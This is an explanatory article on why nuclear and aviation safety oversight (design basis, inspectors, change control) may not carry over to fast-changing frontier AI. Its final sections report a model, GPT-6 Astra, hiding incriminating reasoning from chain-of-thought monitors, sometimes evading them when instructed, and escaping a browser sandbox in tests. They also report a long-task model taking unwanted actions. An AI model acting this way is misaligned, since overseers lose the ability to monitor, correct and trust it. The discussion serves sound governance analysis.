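# Why vigilance institutions from stable technologies may not transfer to advancing AI

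## What are vigilance institutions, and why look to them for AI?

A vigilance institution is a standing body or rule that keeps people looking for danger when no accident has happened for a long time. Nuclear power and civil aviation have well-developed examples, such as regulators that station inspectors at reactors, licences that require a plant to be able to survive a list of accidents, and laws that require operators to report small faults. Some researchers and at least one head of an AI company have pointed to these as precedents for AI. Others doubt that they would work for AI, because it changes much more from year to year than a reactor or an airliner does.

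Such institutions are necessary because attention fades. Drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, the psychologist James Reason argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that people expect safe outcomes and so have nothing to notice. They presume that nothing is happening, and that nothing will happen if they carry on as before, while they face pressure to produce every day. Reason thought this presumption wrong, because keeping an outcome steady takes a lot of continuous work. Where bad events are too rare to keep people wary, his remedy was to gather the right kinds of data.

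Low accident counts can also mislead the people who keep them. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015), a literature review, describes industries whose figures for minor incidents and injuries had levelled off but which were still sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

### A quiet year at one reactor

The Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri is a fair example of how people stay alert when little goes wrong. Its single pressurised water reactor first ran in October 1984. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has extended its licence to 2044, according to *Callaway Energy Center Facts and Statistics*, a fact sheet from its owner, Ameren Missouri. The NRC (2026) concluded that Callaway operated safely throughout 2025 and that all its inspection findings were of very low safety significance. This was an ordinary result. The American Nuclear Society's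 *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that 90 of the country's 95 commercial reactors earned the top grade for the year. The NRC put the other five one grade lower, with one or two items of low significance to resolve.

The grade depends on the plant's design basis. A design basis is the written list of conditions and accidents that a builder must show a plant or aircraft can withstand. According to the NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis accident*, a nuclear plant must withstand these accidents without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. A companion entry, *Design-basis phenomena*, applies the same test to earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes and floods.

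Loss of coolant is the standard case. Water carries heat out of the reactor core, and a broken pipe could drain that water. Designers have to assume this has happened, however unlikely they think it is, and give the plant an emergency system that can cool the core and shut down the reactor.

For an earthquake, the list contains a particular ground motion, which engineers derived from geological study of the site. Because the figure is written down, people can check it against later knowledge. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC had US plants recalculate their earthquake hazard. At Callaway, the new estimate exceeded the design figure at some shaking frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz, and the owner had to carry out a seismic risk assessment. In August 2025, NRC staff reassessed the hazard with a newer model of how the central and eastern United States shakes, although no earthquake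 had prompted them to. The NRC's *Callaway Plant, Unit No. 1* (2025) presents the revised hazard curves. The staff took no further action for the time being.

The owner may alter the plant, but change-control rules determine which modifications need new safety analysis or approval. Ameren Missouri's *10 CFR 50.59 and 10 CFR 72.48 Summary Report* lists two changes that required a formal evaluation between June 2021 and November 2022. Other changes need a licence amendment. In February 2025 the company applied to revise the frequency ranges that its emergency diesel generators must meet in tests. The NRC issued the amendment, *Callaway Plant, Unit No. 1* (2026), fourteen months later.

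The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at the site. Two of them signed the NRC's *Callaway Plant* (2025), which covers the first three months of that year. Most of their work was undramatic. They checked the alignment of a cooling-water line in January and watched an unannounced fire drill in February. In March they checked storm preparations before a day of thunderstorms, followed up on a pinhole leak in a pipe, and examined a reading of unexplained coolant leakage that was more than three standard deviations above average. They also reviewed two modifications, a new valve controller and a replacement length of pipe.

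They also wrote up three violations, all involving one valve. It sits where the emergency cooling system joins the reactor's piping and keeps reactor coolant from flowing back into that system. In July 2019 operators saw the level rising in an emergency water tank behind the valve, which suggested a leak, and staff later repaired the valve during a refuelling outage. On 9 and 10 May 2022, during the same outage, water from the tank twice surged into piping that operators believed was full but was partly empty. The shock bent the arm that holds the valve's disc, and nobody realised. When the valve failed a leak test on 26 May, workers knocked it until the sound of flow stopped. It then passed, and the plant started up. The valve failed again in October 2023, and knocking did not help. Staff opened it on 1 November, found the bent arm and replaced the internal parts.

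The inspectors faulted the owner for not repairing the valve after the first failed test, for missing the damage, and for work instructions so lacking in detail that the knocking had marked the valve's body. They rated all three violations at the lowest level of significance. The damage went undiscovered for nearly eighteen months, and about another eighteen months passed before the violations appeared in a public report. The plant's own leak tests revealed the fault, although one of them had at first been falsely reassuring.

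Callaway's staff record faults like these in internal condition reports, which seem to be numbered in sequence each year. A report on the failed test of May 2022 is number 3,677, and one from 25 October 2023 is number 7,958. That would mean staff were filing about 25 a day in both years, most of them presumably trivial. Few faults lead to a formal event report to the NRC. Ameren Missouri's first of 2025, judging by its number, was *Licensee Event Report 2025-001-00* (2025), sent on 1 July. It concerned a tank of refuelling water whose level had fallen below the permitted limit, which could have kept a safety system from working in an accident.

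A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could have. The low tank is a weak example because it would have led to harm only if a separate accident had happened while the level was down. Analysts still want such cases reported because some are precursors, meaning that they complete part of a known path to a severe accident.

All of this takes thousands of inspection hours per reactor each year, and regulators can fall behind too. In assessing its own oversight programme for 2025, the NRC (2026) rated three of 17 measures red, including completion of the baseline inspections.

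Airliners are regulated similarly, except that the regulator approves a type of aircraft, and the approval covers every aircraft built to that design. The manufacturer must show, among other things, that the aircraft can continue its take-off if an engine fails late in the run, and that its structure can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Significant design changes need separate approval. Even in an uneventful year, each aircraft goes through scheduled checks, ranging from a walk-round before departure to inspections that take it out of service. If mechanics find a dangerous crack in one aircraft, the regulator can order airlines to inspect every other aircraft of the type. Pilots report their own mistakes, in some countries through confidential channels. This work continues even when accidents are rare. IATA, the airlines' association, counted 2012 as the safest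 year on record. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, responded to that record by calling for further improvement, because traffic would keep growing and safety had to improve just to keep the number of accidents from rising.

### Carrying the model over to AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps, so it can carry out tasks that a chatbot would only describe. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which developers often run before release. For example, it might measure whether the model could help an amateur break into a computer network. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, documents that list the dangerous abilities they will test for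 and the precautions they will take if they find those abilities.

On paper this somewhat resembles the nuclear routine, but the resemblance is weaker in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, where Bengüsu Özcan compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. In those four industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products meet the standard, usually by testing them under predefined conditions, and outside inspectors check at the start and continue to check afterwards. In AI, Özcan found mainly self-governance by private firms, with government oversight based mostly on voluntary commitments. Both the precautions and the conditions meant to trigger them were loosely defined.

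Vigilance institutions attract interest as models for AI because they can act before a catastrophe, and many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and curb its spread to weapons, was a precedent for regulating AI. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich responded to such appeals in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, arguing that history offers lessons but no blueprints. She pointed out that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the IAEA, and that governments eventually adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof available.

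How far scholars share Altman's confidence depends on which part of the nuclear record they study. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI and sorted them into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, for example physicists' attempts before 1945 to keep fission research secret;
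- international security and strategy, including deterrence between rival powers;
- international institutions and agreements, where an "IAEA for AI" is the recurring idea;
- domestic safety regulation, which takes in reactor oversight along with aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance.

Vigilance institutions belong mainly to domestic safety regulation. Researchers in that field study the NRC and its aviation counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration. Some want developers to prove in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. Several want a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit companies or respond to incidents, and one suggests that developers settle in advance which events they must report. Hatz calls this literature "quite optimistic" because these researchers believe that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks and adapt them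 over time.

That optimism calls for some caution. Hatz cites only seven works on this category and describes it as relatively new. The review also excluded any work that made no recommendation for AI, so it was less likely to include a scholar who had examined reactor oversight and found nothing worth copying. And the seven works seem to discuss problems other than speed. Hatz reports that they raise the opacity of AI models, technology companies' control over them, unclear safety goals and sensitive information, though one does stress that new abilities can emerge and that the setting keeps changing. The complaint that AI develops faster than institutions can respond appears in the work on international bodies, which is much more sceptical.

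Hatz does not think such differences invalidate the comparison, because nuclear history can supply concepts, make bold proposals respectable, and help people avoid approaches that will not work. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not settle whether an inspectorate modelled on nuclear ones would catch anything at an AI company.

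The doubt on that point starts with how little Callaway changes. Its owner could spend years tracing a problem with one valve, from a rising water level in 2019 to a bent arm in 2023, because the valve was still doing the same job when the owner found the cause. NRC staff could test a decades-old earthquake figure against new science because the plant it described was still operating. A fourteen-month wait for a ruling on diesel generators is tolerable because the generators will still be there when it comes. A quiet 2025 is some evidence that 2026 will be quiet too, since nearly the same reactor will be running.

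Doubters say that without that continuity, the same diligence may produce careful findings about a system that its developer has already replaced. Those who favour transfer reply that regulators can adapt the methods, and they can fairly add that the nuclear bodies have also had to absorb surprises, such as Fukushima. Both sides can agree that somebody should monitor frontier models, but they disagree about how much of the monitoring at Callaway depends on the plant not changing, and so about whether a year without an AI accident should reassure anyone.

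## What must a technology be like for these institutions to work?

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, thinks tests, calculations and inspections alone could not have made airliners as safe as they are, or shown how safe they had become. In his account, people learned both by flying much the same aircraft for an enormous number of hours and studying what went wrong. He adds in *Rational Accidents* that aviation's methods transfer poorly to other technologies. If he is right, a regulator who borrows aviation's procedures but not its slow-changing designs is missing what contributed most to its safety.

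### How anyone knows that an airliner is safe

Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* begins with a machine that may fail no more than once in 10,000 hours. Its designers must understand what could happen to it in that time, including freak weather, slow corrosion and odd combinations of software inputs. They rely on tests and models, which always simplify the world. Cutting the failure rate to one in 100,000 hours means foreseeing events ten times as rare, and each further cut makes it more likely that the tests have missed something important. The accident record implies that an airliner's critical systems go more than a billion hours between failures, which is about 114,000 years and far too long to test.

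US certification nevertheless requires a figure of this size. According to the National Academies' *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, analyses must show that the chance of losing the aircraft through any failure, or combination of failures, is one in a billion or less. Designers achieve this largely through redundancy, fitting more than one of anything essential. If a system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup does the same, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if nothing can disable both systems together. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash at 37,000 feet and all four of its engines stopped, though the crew restarted them and landed. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that ambiguities in regulators' reasoning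 about redundancy make their predictions imperfect.

Downer (2023) calls the reliability of airliners an aviation paradox, because engineers should not have been able to achieve it. His explanation is that they calculated what they could and learned the rest from crashes and close calls. This took decades, a lot of money and a willingness to accept blame. It also took restraint from manufacturers, who put off or gave up new materials and layouts that promised a commercial advantage. The lessons of one generation of aircraft therefore still applied to the next. In *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, Spinardi and Slayton (2015) wrote that long-range airliners had changed only incrementally in fifty years, keeping the same tube-shaped fuselage, swept wings and mostly aluminium structure.

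The number of hours a technology has been in use also matters. In *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, a summary of Downer's book, Hongbin Li puts jetliner flying at about 45 million hours a year. At that rate, the world fleet takes about 22 years to fly a billion hours. Most of the evidence for a new aircraft's safety therefore comes from flights by older aircraft, and it is reliable only to the extent that the new aircraft resembles them.

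### Why reactors lack such a record

Li estimates that nuclear power had accumulated about 17,000 reactor-years of operation by 2019, or roughly 150 million hours. Airliners fly that many hours in just over three years. Reactors also differ considerably, so only some of those hours are evidence about any one design.

In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) compare this thin record with what designers claim. Their example is the AP1000, a reactor that the NRC approved in 2005. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, calculated that the reactor's core would melt once in 2.4 million years of operation. If all of the world's roughly 450 reactors were AP1000s, they would need more than 5,000 years to accumulate that much operating time.

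Without a usable record, engineers must infer a reactor's failure rate from tests of its parts and models of how those parts interact. Downer and Ramana conclude that the resulting figure reflects the engineers' confidence in their own understanding. They note that it would be almost nonsensical for experts to be 99.9999999 per cent certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80 per cent certain that this number is correct.

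Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a similar point about global catastrophes. When an expert calculates a probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the accident and A is the statement that the analysis is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

and the designer has calculated only P(X | A). Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is one chance in ten that the AP1000 analysis has missed something serious, and that in that case the core melts once in 10,000 years. The second term is then one in 100,000 a year, more than twenty times the figure that Westinghouse calculated.

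Downer and Ramana add that engineers who misunderstand a reactor will both miscalculate its reliability and build the misunderstanding into the plant, whereas a forecaster's mistake does not change the weather.

A dispute inside the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates the problem. The AP1000 reactor's outer building holds up a tank of emergency cooling water, and Westinghouse planned to assemble it from factory-made modules of steel and concrete. One type of module, meant for about 60 per cent of the walls, proved too brittle in a standard test. Westinghouse lacked the facilities to run another of the tests and used computer models instead. John Ma, a structural engineer who had been at the NRC since its founding, formally objected. The agency replied that the failed test was not written for a first-of-a-kind structure like this one. Ma thought the novelty was a reason for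 more caution. The NRC conceded that changes to meet his objections would make the building more robust, but said it had no power to require them. The NRC had someone who noticed the problem and a procedure for raising it, but the standard came from experience with other kinds of structure, and the two sides could not agree on what the result meant for a new one.

### Objections to Downer

*Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (William Collins, 2022), a blog essay responding to an earlier paper by Downer about Fukushima, denies that reactors are special. Collins argues that every engineering failure is a failure of the design basis, and that someone had declared every collapsed bridge and dam safe. Societies learn from such failures and keep building. He counts 1,645 dam failures in the United States since records began in 1848.

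Collins argues reasonably that people judge nuclear accidents more harshly than deadlier ones, and that any risk has to be weighed against its benefits. But he accepts that reactor cores have melted more often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, over a hundred times the rate that designers claim for new plants. The comparison is slightly unfair because the designers of the new plants learned from the old ones, but nobody has run the new plants long enough to check the claimed rate. Collins's example of dams also supports Downer's argument, because about ten dams fail each year in one country, which gives engineers the statistics they lack for reactors.

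The historian Edward Constant, whom Downer and Ramana quote, makes the more practical objection that "most of our stuff more or less works most of the time". Engineers do not need perfect theories to build good bridges. Downer and Ramana agree, but think this defence weakens as the required reliability rises, because people can see whether a bridge stands up but not whether a reactor will melt down once in a million years or once in a thousand.

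Others explain the safety record differently. Jack Devanney, a critic of the NRC, credits the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) requirement that prototypes pass full-scale tests. Such tests can catch a weak wing, but they cannot reproduce a billion hours of service. *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear risk, argues that gradual improvements in probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind figures like Westinghouse's, made American plants both safer and more efficient. A review of the book on LessWrong questions whether the calculations deserve so much credit, because accumulated experience and maturing technology also preceded the improvement. Research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, attributes good records to habits like constant attention to small failures, but also to stable technical processes.

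A more general weakness of Downer's argument is that it rests on one success. Airliners are the only technology he credits with this degree of reliability, and they had frequent flights, public crashes and nervous customers as well as a stable design. He shows convincingly that calculation alone did not make them this reliable, but it is harder to say how much each of the other factors contributed.

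### Six conditions

Downer's argument, the routines at Callaway and the wider literature suggest six features that a technology needs for vigilance institutions of the inherited kind to work on it. The arrangement of the list is this reference's own and does not appear in any of the works cited.

1. Its hazards can be listed in advance. Without such a list there can be no design basis, and inspectors do not know what to check. No list is complete, as the ash cloud of 1982 showed, but it has to cover most of what goes wrong.
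2. Its design changes slowly. The relevant comparison is with the time people need to find a fault, understand it and correct it, which for Callaway's valve was about eighteen months.
3. People can recognise failures and grade them. A valve either leaks more than its limit or it does not, and the NRC has a scale for how much that matters. Staff who cannot say what normal operation looks like will not notice a near miss.
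4. Outsiders hear of failures. Airliner crashes are hard to hide, and reactor owners must report certain events. By contrast, when the Banqiao dam and others in China collapsed in 1975, in a disaster that Collins says killed an estimated 230,000 people, the authorities kept it secret until the 1990s. Engineers elsewhere had little chance to learn from it.
5. Inspectors understand what they inspect and can reach it. Downer and Ramana mention the Salem plant in New Jersey, where corrosion had reached a late stage by 2009 because people considered the area inaccessible. Expertise can be just as hard to get. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of how the FAA approves aircraft types, treats this as a reason why regulators end up judging the people who build an aircraft in place of the machine.
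6. The thing inspected does not behave differently under inspection. A pipe corrodes at the same rate whoever is looking. People are less consistent, so an unannounced fire drill is more informative than an announced one. Engineers can also build machines that fail this condition. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly until the test was over.

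All six conditions are matters of degree, and no industry meets them perfectly. They also depend on one another. For example, a new design brings hazards that are not on the list and makes some of the inspectors' knowledge obsolete. Slow change is especially valuable because it gives people time to correct lapses in the other conditions.

### Reactors that outgrew experience

Slow change is also the condition that the older industries met least consistently. In early 1966, no commercial power reactor in the United States produced more than about 300 megawatts of electricity. That year the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered two reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts each for Browns Ferry in Alabama, and other utilities soon ordered plants of similar size. Larger plants were expected to produce cheaper power. They took so long to build that manufacturers sold many of them before anyone had operated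 the first. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the NRC's official account, covers this period.

The growth in reactor size changed which precautions mattered. A larger core produces more heat, and it keeps producing some after the reactor shuts down. Regulators had counted on a small reactor's containment building to hold radioactive material even if the core melted. By 1966, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the mid-1970s, doubted that a containment building could hold the molten core of a much larger plant. Preventing a meltdown therefore became much more important, and so did the emergency cooling system.

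Nobody had shown that the cooling systems would work at that scale. In small experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break before it could cool the mock core. The Commission issued provisional rules in 1971 and, after more than a year of hearings, stricter ones at the end of 1973. That year it also advised a ceiling on reactor size, equivalent to about 1,300 megawatts of electricity. The first test of a major loss of coolant on a working reactor, a small one built for the purpose, took place in December 1978, when about 70 commercial reactors were already running in the United States. An NRC history of the 1960s describes overwhelming public acceptance of nuclear power early in the decade and growing scepticism by its end.

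Vigilance partly worked, in that the Commission's advisers identified a serious problem before any accident revealed it, and regulators eventually tightened the rules. But the plants went ahead while research on the problem was still under way.

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and coolant drained out through it, whereas the hearings had focused mainly on a large pipe break. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The reactor had been in commercial service for three months. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, a plant from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the water. Their reactor was at low power, and they realised what was happening in time. After this close precursor, an engineer at the manufacturer pressed for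 new instructions, but they did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

The episode suggests that regulators focused on the most dramatic accident on their list and paid too little attention to a lesser one, in an industry that was still learning to share its experience. The growth in reactor size is too simple an explanation, since a smaller plant could have had the same valve and the same confusion.

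In response, according to an NRC booklet, the agency paid more attention to severe accidents and human factors, and expanded its limited resident-inspector programme into a permanent one at every commercial site. Callaway's inspectors are a product of that change. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* records that the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set uniform standards.

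### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's best-known recent failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, began with a change that looked small. The original 737 won approval in 1967. For the MAX, which entered service in 2017, Boeing fitted larger engines further forward on the wings, and this affected how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

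MCAS originally activated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two kinds of signal to start and could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped one of the signals and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could then activate repeatedly based on a single sensor on the outside of the aircraft, and if that sensor failed, the software would keep pushing the nose down.

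Several safeguards might have caught this, but the FAA approved the MAX as a derivative of the older 737, so much of the original design did not need re-examining. The FAA had also delegated many certification tasks to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, and some FAA engineers did not know how powerful MCAS had become. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot, in the cockpit by chance, helped the crew recover, but their written report omitted some of the most alarming details. The same aircraft crashed the next morning, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. That December it estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.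 On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

Downer identifies a weakness in change control: regulators can demand closer scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but they can never define exactly what a light modification is. Change control failed at this point with the MAX. Most of the aircraft's features, such as the shape of its fuselage, were old, but the part of the design that killed people was new.

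Even so, Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, not to the kind of error his theory concerns, which is hidden in reasonable beliefs and would be missed even by careful engineers. He connects these shortcomings with reports that managers had displaced engineers in Boeing's culture. He says much the same of a MAX that lost a panel from its fuselage in January 2024, apparently because somebody had failed to fit the bolts. On this reading, change was only part of the trouble, and a more careful company could have made the same modification safely.

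### Does vigilance fail under change, or recover?

People who emphasise recovery can point out that regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide, that the United States kept it on the ground for twenty months, and that Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors and act only once. In 2020 Congress also tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers. The Boeing 787 is an even better example for them, because the FAA grounded it in January 2013, before anyone had died. The aircraft had a largely composite structure and new lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had estimated that a battery would vent smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed seriously in the fleet's first 52,000. The 787 returned to service that spring with a stronger battery enclosure.

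But the circumstances of these recoveries were favourable. Investigators had wreckage and flight recorders, or a burnt battery, to examine. Every aircraft of the type shared the fault, so a single order could cover them all, and the design did not otherwise change while Boeing fixed it. Nuclear regulators had even more time. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of that decade, and according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*, federal waste law in the 1980s was based on the assumption that there would be very little nuclear development beyond the existing plants. The reforms after Three Mile Island therefore applied to a fleet that had almost stopped changing. These cases are good evidence that vigilance can recover after rapid change, but much weaker evidence that it can keep up while the change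 is happening.

Defenders of transfer also reply that neither technology was ever as stable as the contrast with AI suggests. Callaway is one of the large reactors that utilities ordered during the boom. *航空機事故に見る技術的リスクとその克服*, a Japanese article on aircraft accidents and technical risk, describes a "fluid stage" of much trial and error and many accidents that new technologies go through before one design becomes dominant. Jet airliners went through this stage in the 1950s, when two de Havilland Comets broke up in the air within three months because repeated pressurisation had fatigued the metal of their cabins.

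This reply is largely right about the history. Aviation's institutions grew up with an unstable technology and helped to make it stable, so stability is partly a choice, as proposals to slow AI development assume. But the industry had many fatal accidents while it was learning. Downer notes in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, or about one for every million miles flown. At today's traffic, that rate would mean more than 7,000 a year. The early industry could learn from its crashes because they were frequent, public and small enough for flying to continue. Learning from accidents in this way is too dangerous when a single one could be a catastrophe.

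## Can an AI model have a design basis?

People who can't risk learning from accidents have to rely more on analysis done beforehand, and they need a way to notice when it no longer applies. A reactor's design basis provides one. Other people have already shown on paper that a plant of a certain description would survive the listed accidents, so an inspector who spends a week at Callaway can check whether the plant still fits that description. This is much easier than working out from scratch whether the plant is safe, which she couldn't do in a week, and she can do it even when nothing has gone wrong.

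### How a reactor's owner decides whether a change matters

The description is in the final safety analysis report, which the owner must keep up to date. The US rule on changes, 10 CFR 50.59, dates from 1962. According to the Federal Register (1999), it is meant to let owners alter a plant without prior approval as long as they maintain the level of safety documented in the report. Regulators built the process around design basis events.

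Under the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner needs a licence amendment if a change affects the technical specifications in the licence, or if it meets any of eight criteria. These cover changes that would:

- make an accident or equipment malfunction that the report already covers more than minimally likelier, or its consequences more than minimally worse (four of the criteria);
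- create the possibility of an accident of a new type, or of a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
- depart from the methods of calculation behind the design basis or the safety analyses.

Suppose an owner wants to replace the analogue controllers on two separate cooling pumps with digital ones that run the same software. A software error could then stop both pumps at once. If the report assumes that only one will fail, this is a malfunction with a new result, and the owner has to apply for an amendment, even if each new controller is more reliable than the one it replaces and the change is an improvement overall. The NRC (1997) explained in a staff paper that the rule determines when the agency must approve a change, not whether the change is safe.

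Most changes don't need that approval. The owner makes the first judgement, but must write down the reasons, keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The Callaway report that listed two formal evaluations in about a year and a half is one of these summaries.

Owners do not always keep to the description. In 1995 it emerged that Millstone Unit 1, in Connecticut, had been refuelling outside its design basis. The written analysis had not prevented this, but it let people recognise the discrepancy without waiting for an accident.

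The NRC is now trying to loosen the rule. In July 2026 it proposed letting owners use calculated risk figures, such as the expected frequency of core damage, to show that an increase is minimal. Owners could also adopt some new methods of analysis without approval if the NRC has approved their programme for validating such methods, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency took comments until 31 August, and its chairman hoped that the commissioners would review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

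Approving a process once, instead of approving each of its products, is attractive for a technology that changes often. But under the NRC's proposal, the risk figures would supplement the existing licensing basis without replacing it, so inspectors would still have a written description to compare the plant with.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Six of the eight criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 refer to something "previously evaluated", and for a frontier model it is often unclear what that could be. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drawing on long experience with critical software such as flight controls. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the system's surroundings and what it must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with the hazards. They then specify how the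 system will work, verify that the finished product conforms, and assemble the overall argument. Bloomfield and Rushby consider all but the last step difficult for a general-purpose model.

When an autopilot is holding altitude, its specification requires it to keep the aircraft within a certain range of a set height, but nobody can write an equally exact specification for how a chatbot should respond to any request. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and care, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it. The Model Spec may be a good training target, but it is less useful to an inspector. At Millstone, a mismatch between the plant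 and its analysis was a warning that something had gone wrong. OpenAI expects its models to depart from the Model Spec for now, so a mismatch is harder to interpret.

A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never software alone, because the danger depends on which aircraft the software is in and what it does there. Developers sell frontier models for uses they have not anticipated. Reactor designers also face endless possibilities, but they can often design for a worst case, because a plant that withstands the largest credible tsunami should withstand smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list enough such cases for AI. One likely reason is that tasks cannot be ranked on a single scale, as waves can be ranked by size. A model that behaves well on a hard task may behave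 badly on an easier one that takes longer or uses different tools.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release evaluations had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations.

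The third gap is in how well a change can be confined to one part of the system. When Callaway's staff replaced the insides of the leaking valve, they could be confident that the work would not affect the diesel generators. A developer who trains a model further alters a large set of numbers that jointly produce everything the model does, so it is much harder to confine a change to one behaviour, or to show afterwards that the rest stayed the same.

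OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model released in September 2026, is a good example. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept more reliably within its authorised limits. But Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra could control this text better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

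OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it judged Astra better behaved overall. Even so, a fault in the model had made the monitors less dependable. A reactor owner would need approval before making a modification that more than minimally increased the likelihood of a safety system malfunctioning, even if the modification had other benefits. OpenAI disclosed the problem on the day it released the model.

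Aviation's experience suggests that the missing specification matters most. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by engineers failing to verify the system against its requirements. They trace the failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to errors in the requirements. Aviation still makes mistakes in deciding what a system must never do, and that decision is harder for a model with no fixed use.

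### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are the nearest substitute for a design basis now in use. They describe abilities a model might acquire rather than accidents a plant must withstand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

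Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security controls the model required. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

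On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It confirmed them on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that material from this test might have contaminated the result, so it built another from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's sandbox, a compartment meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer outside.

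OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement but initially limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also mistakenly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The threshold did some of what a vigilance institution should do. OpenAI wrote it sixteen months before it was needed, recognised that a model was approaching it, told the public and delayed parts of the model's development. But OpenAI only partly halted development. It paused some training for two weeks after a separate security incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before formally placing Astra at the Critical level.

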